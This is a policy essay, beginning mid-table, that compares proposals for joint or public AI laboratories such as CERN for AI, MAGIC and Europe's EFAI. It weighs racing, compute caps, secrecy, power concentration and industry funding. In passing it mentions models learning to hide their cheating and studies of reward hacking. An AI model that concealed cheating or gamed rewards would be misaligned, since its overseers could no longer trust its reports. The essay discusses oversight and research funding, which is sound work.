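|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Project | A few governments, companies and civil society groups, then many countries | A lot of compute, no stated budget | Safety methods and tests | Carry on, and share models |
| Bengio's network | Democracies | Mostly public money, no stated budget | Defensive AI at or beyond the frontier | Carry on, under regulation |
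| CERN for AI | EU and EEA countries, Britain, Switzerland and Canada | €30–35 billion over three years, including about €25 billion for data centres | General-purpose AI, applications and chips | Carry on, and can fund programmes or buy licences |
| MAGIC | Any country that joins the ban | No stated budget, but sole right to large training runs | The most advanced AI, if it can prove it safe | Can build only smaller or narrow systems, such as AI for medical scans |

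The CERN for AI's budget works out at €10 billion or more a year. Governments worldwide now seem to spend at most about 1% of that on alignment. Most of the CERN for AI's budget would pay for computers, and much of the rest for products and chips, so a government that mainly wanted alignment research could buy it far more cheaply.

### Who would have to stop

A joint laboratory removes a reason to race only if its members stop competing outside it. Otherwise it may be one more competitor. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, two evenly matched and hostile teams accept a 50% risk of disaster. A joint laboratory could change this in several ways:

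- If both teams close their own projects and work in the laboratory, they have nobody to beat and can take every precaution.
- If both teams keep racing and the laboratory races them on the same terms, the risk rises to 67%.
- If the laboratory always takes every precaution while the others behave as before, it wins only about 4% of the time, and the risk falls to 48%.

A laboratory that only does safety research, like the AI Safety Project, doesn't change the number of competitors, so its effect on the race depends on whether its research reduces what developers give up by being cautious.

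A careful laboratory with far more resources than its rivals could do better than 4%. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, rivals give up when one developer gets a huge subsidy. But €25 billion of data centres wouldn't create that kind of lead over companies that plan to invest hundreds of billions.

*Taking control* (2023) pairs MAGIC with a worldwide cap on compute, so that MAGIC's researchers wouldn't have to race anyone. To enforce such a limit, Hausenloy and colleagues propose that governments order cloud companies to block large training runs. Members would check each other's enforcement, keep a register of advanced chips, and refuse to sell chips to countries that didn't join.

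The suggested limit is 10²⁴ calculations for one training run. If a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, 1,000 chips would reach the limit in 29 days, which would cost about £1.4 million at £2 per chip per hour. Inspectors would have to watch many more organisations than the few frontier developers. They would also have to lower the limit as training became more efficient. If efficiency doubled every year, after three years a developer could train an equally capable model with an eighth of the compute.

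Governments would also have to agree on who stops first. In 1946 the United States proposed an international Atomic Development Authority to control dangerous nuclear work everywhere. It wanted to keep its own bombs until the system was working, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb three years later. Similarly, a country leading in AI would have reason to delay closing its own projects, and its rivals would have reason to distrust it.

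Hausenloy and colleagues leave political feasibility aside. They suggest that the United States and a few other countries could start with national bans, since these countries oversee most advanced AI development. Those bans might slow the race among Western companies, but China would have to join before the race between states could end.

### Europe's new laboratory

Europe has started to build a joint laboratory, much smaller than the CERN for AI and with a different purpose. On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) describes the initiative as combining public computing capacity with private investment.

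EFAI will be a non-profit with more than €1 billion in initial funding and should open in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports that companies have pledged €800 million over five years. If the total includes those pledges, private money could make up nearly 80% of it.

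Spread over five years, €1 billion is €200 million a year, about 2% of what the CERN for AI would spend. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an article written by AI agents, puts EFAI's computing at 100 million chip-hours a year, the equivalent of about 11,400 chips running constantly. That may not be enough to compete with the leading developers, but at the speed assumed above it would allow more than 100 training runs a year at MAGIC's limit. MAGIC would make EFAI's larger projects illegal.

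The European Commission is offering €10 billion towards seven data centres with at least 100,000 chips each, and hopes private investors will add €20 billion, McNeil (2026) reports in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*. But Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, reports that only about €1 billion has been committed, and the chips would still be American.

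The priorities reported for EFAI do not include alignment. *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* (Bertuzzi, 2026) describes plans for what appears to be the same laboratory. Its early priorities included AI agents, robots and models of the physical world, and it would help researchers start companies. Germany is also spending €125 million on a programme to create frontier laboratories and reduce reliance on American and Chinese technology, according to *Germany allocates €125m to pan-European AI lab effort* (TechCentral.ie, 2026).

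The Centre for Future Generations argues that a public-private non-profit can escape the pressure to "release or perish" that drives leading developers. A laboratory that doesn't need to sell anything could be more patient, but if ministers fund it to win the AI race, they will probably expect it to move quickly. At the Paris conference where EFAI was launched, Emmanuel Macron said of Europe's position in AI that "we can win this race and we want to win this race", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*.

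EFAI is probably too small to speed up the race much, but it shows that governments can agree to share a laboratory even if they haven't agreed to stop competing.

### What public control could add

Company directors answer to investors, while ministers answer to voters, who would suffer in an AI accident. A public laboratory could therefore work on a danger that no customer will pay to remove. For example, Bengio points out that an AI system that can't act on its own is safer but has fewer commercial uses. A company would have to give up sales to develop such a system, but a public laboratory doesn't depend on sales.

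Public control could also spread decision-making more widely. In *European Public AI*, Tarkowski and Sieker (2026) object that a few companies outside Europe control most of AI, from computers and data to applications. Voters outside those companies' home countries have almost no influence over them. Several countries would at least have a vote in a joint laboratory.

Government ownership can weaken accountability if the same officials develop AI and regulate it. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split the agency in the 1970s, partly because critics thought that promoting the industry had made it a weak regulator. A government that runs a frontier AI laboratory should likewise have a separate body inspect it.

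Publicly governed research is also supposed to make it easier to publish awkward results. Suppose researchers discover that a popular training method teaches models to hide their cheating. A company that uses the method might lose customers by publishing this. A public laboratory has no customers to lose, but some of the designs would keep a lot of research secret:

- Ho and colleagues would publish safety findings and license commercially valuable inventions to member states.
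- Petropoulos and colleagues would make openness the default, but their most sensitive teams would work in secure facilities.
- Bengio's laboratories would keep much of their work confidential, so that attackers couldn't study the defences.
- MAGIC's scientists could go to prison for revealing classified information.

Bengio's reason for keeping research secret applies more to defences than to alignment. An attacker who knows how a cyber defence works may find a way around it. Knowing why models cheat is less useful to an attacker, and other developers need that knowledge to fix their own systems. A network like his could publish most of its alignment research and still protect its defences.

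Secrecy may also fail. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that governments can keep secrets. The American public knew little about the project, but Klaus Fuchs passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. A laboratory could therefore hide its work from voters while a rival still learned about it.

Petropoulos and colleagues suggest protecting whistleblowers, telling the public what models can do while they are still in training, and publishing parts of internal audits. These measures would help outsiders judge a secret programme, but ministers could withdraw them in a crisis.

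### Power and military use

A laboratory with the world's best AI would give enormous power to whoever controlled it. *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025) lists the concentration of power as a catastrophic risk, alongside losing control of AI. A monopoly removes competitors who could expose abuses or build something to counter them. MAGIC would have many member countries, but a few could still dominate it if they supplied the money, chips and site.

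Voting rules don't necessarily prevent this. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest giving larger votes to countries that invest more, and requiring more than a simple majority for major decisions. With a two-thirds threshold, a country that paid 40% of the cost and held 40% of the votes could block any major decision on its own. Equal votes would stop that, but the largest funder might then refuse to pay.

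In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very capable AI, examine a related proposal to merge Western efforts to build AGI into a single project. The merger would end the race among Western companies, but it could intensify the one with China. It might improve security, though it would also create a more tempting target for spies. They tentatively conclude that merging would be a mistake, mainly because it would concentrate too much power.

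One reply is that private competition can concentrate power too, if one company gets far ahead and becomes a monopoly with fewer public controls. This is a good reason to prepare rules for such a company, but it doesn't require governments to create a monopoly themselves. A laboratory limited to alignment research would avoid most of the concentration of power, because it wouldn't own the most powerful systems.

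Military use is harder to rule out. Bengio warns that governments could use their funding to pursue military or economic dominance, or an advantage over opponents at home. He wants the laboratories' rules to forbid the pursuit of military and economic dominance, and he wants democracies to negotiate the funding together so that no single government sets the terms. Yet he also expects the laboratories to work closely with national security agencies, which would deploy the laboratories' defences. An agency given an AI that can find weaknesses in computer networks could use it to attack as well as defend.

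A ban on military work, like the one at CERN, would bind an alignment laboratory's staff, but it couldn't stop a government from using published methods to build weapons that follow commands more reliably.

### Slow decisions and new governments

Governments take a long time to set up joint institutions. In July 2024, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen proposed pooling Europe's AI resources on the model of CERN (The Next Web, 2024). EFAI is expected to open nearly three years after that proposal. *Europe's planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* (Bertuzzi, 2026) gave late March 2026 as the launch date for what seems to be the same project, so even the announcement slipped by about eight months.

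Once a laboratory exists, politicians can slow it down by interfering. Petropoulos and colleagues worry that member countries would favour projects that help their own industries, a temptation that also affected ITER. They propose that national representatives decide strategy, appoint the director and approve major releases, but leave daily decisions to the director and researchers. The European Space Agency divides decisions similarly.

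A change of government can do more damage. Petropoulos and colleagues want members to commit money for the long term, partly because AI chips last only about four years. Replacing €25 billion of equipment that often would cost more than €6 billion a year. If a new government stopped paying, the laboratory might have to rent out its computers or sell more services to companies, and would lose some of its independence from profit. Alignment research that needs less hardware would be easier to protect from cuts.

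A public laboratory can also draw researchers away from places where they are needed. Ho and colleagues note that safety researchers may do better work close to the systems they study, and suggest joint appointments with companies. But if 50 researchers left frontier developers for the laboratory and spent one day a week at their old employers, the developers would still lose the equivalent of 40 full-time researchers. Developers might also leave safety to the laboratory. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) warns that a joint project could discourage leading developers from doing their own safety research.

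### How a rival would see it

A state project to build superintelligence could frighten rivals into attacking it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rivals would try to stop a country from building a technology that could give it lasting dominance. They might steal the project's secrets, sabotage its training runs with cyberattacks or, in the worst case, bomb its data centres. The three compare this to nuclear deterrence and call it "mutual assured AI malfunction".

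Suppose a rival thinks a project has a 30% chance of giving its owner permanent dominance, which would be a loss of 1,000 for the rival. Sabotage would certainly work, but the rival would lose 100 by attempting it, including the risk of retaliation. The rival expects to lose 300 by waiting, so it attacks. If it thinks the chance of dominance is only 1%, it expects to lose 10 by waiting and leaves the project alone.

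The argument is strongest against a secret national project that openly aims for dominance. It is much weaker against a laboratory that studies alignment, publishes its methods and has no frontier models of its own. Including the rival country would weaken the argument further, because the rival's scientists could see what the laboratory was doing. Bengio's network would fall somewhere in between. Democracies might regard its secret and highly intelligent AI as defensive, but a country outside the network would have little reason to believe them.

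Leaving AI to companies doesn't remove the danger. A rival may see a private developer as part of its home government's plans and consider sabotaging the company, especially if that government protects it, buys its systems and restricts chip exports to help it stay ahead. Deterrence could also fail if a rival notices a project too late or wrongly believes that one is close to success. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang give governments a good reason to avoid a crash programme, but not to avoid public research in general.

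### When companies help to pay

Public control is less clear when companies provide part of the money, as they do for EFAI and the Alignment Project. In the CERN for AI, a company could fund a particular research programme, often in return for part of the intellectual property. Companies could also fund programmes in exchange for access to models, or contribute staff and data.

A company that contributes to alignment grants may get useful methods, early news of results, contact with researchers it could hire, and goodwill. It may also gain an argument against regulation if politicians think it already pays its share. None of this is necessarily bad, since a company that expects to use the research has a reason to pay attention to it, and the public may get more research for its money.

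Companies could steer public programmes away from questions that might embarrass them by funding other projects, without suppressing any research. Suppose public money pays for four projects that would help companies improve their products and four that test companies' safety claims. If a company pays for two more of the first kind, the programme has six projects that help companies and four that test their claims. The government could restore the balance by moving one of its grants from the first kind to the second, but only if it tracks how many of each the programme has.

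There appears to be no published evidence that companies have distorted public grants for alignment, but the field is young and funders rarely publish enough for outsiders to check. In medicine, where the evidence is better, the Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) found that drug and device studies with company sponsors were about a third more likely than others to reach favourable conclusions. Those sponsors often had a product at stake in the study itself, so the effect on a mixed public fund may be smaller.

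When a company helps pay for research, a public agency can limit the company's influence by choosing which projects to fund. Amazon and the US National Science Foundation shared the cost of a programme on fairness in AI from 2019, and the foundation made the awards through its usual review. In *Don't let industry write the rules for AI* (2019), the legal scholar Yochai Benkler still objected that the partnership lent Amazon the foundation's legitimacy and weakened public research as a counterweight to industry. His concern is reasonable because a company can influence which subjects a programme covers before anyone applies.

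Petropoulos and colleagues would let companies advise the CERN for AI but not run it, and would give national representatives their own independent experts so that they didn't have to rely on the laboratory's staff. Funds for alignment could add some cheap safeguards, such as pooling company money, publishing each contributor's conditions, and reserving a fixed share of public money for research that checks companies' claims. If companies score proposals, as funders of the Alignment Project can, the organisers could also publish what the ranking would have been without those scores.

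These safeguards may put some companies off. A company that would pay £5 million for projects of its choice might pay only £2 million into a common pot. If public money is scarce, a funder could reasonably accept the £5 million for work that clearly benefits everyone, but refuse it for audits of the company's own models.

### Arm's-length funding

With arm's-length funding, ministers set a budget and a broad purpose, and an independent body chooses the research. Britain has long done this under the Haldane principle, by which researchers judge individual proposals. ARIA has even more freedom. The law that created it lets ministers appoint its chair and intervene on national security grounds, but not abolish it in its first ten years.

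This arrangement keeps several advantages of public money. The funder doesn't need to make a profit, can require researchers to publish, and can support work that companies would rather not do. The arrangement avoids some dangers of public control, since ministers don't own a powerful AI system and can't easily redirect each project to suit this year's priorities. A rival also has less reason to fear 60 university teams than a secret state laboratory.

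Ministers can still cut the budget or appoint friends to the board. Longer funding agreements help with the first problem, and fixed terms for board members help with the second. Independent experts may also favour their colleagues' methods, or hope to work for the companies whose safety claims they fund others to test. They should declare these interests and stay out of decisions that involve them.

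Petropoulos and colleagues object on the more basic ground that AI is already political. They want political representatives on the CERN for AI's board because they fear that a board that only looked neutral would invite hidden influence. Their argument is persuasive for a laboratory that decides whether to release a dangerous model, since voters should be able to remove the people who make that decision, but less so for a fund that decides whether to support a study of reward hacking.

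An arm's-length funder also can't force a company to open its models, and it can't give every researcher a security clearance. A government institute could run the shared secure facility that such work needs, while an independent panel picked the teams. The institute could delay publication of a dangerous result, but it would have to give a reason to a reviewer outside the government, and embarrassment to the minister or the model's developer would not be enough alone.
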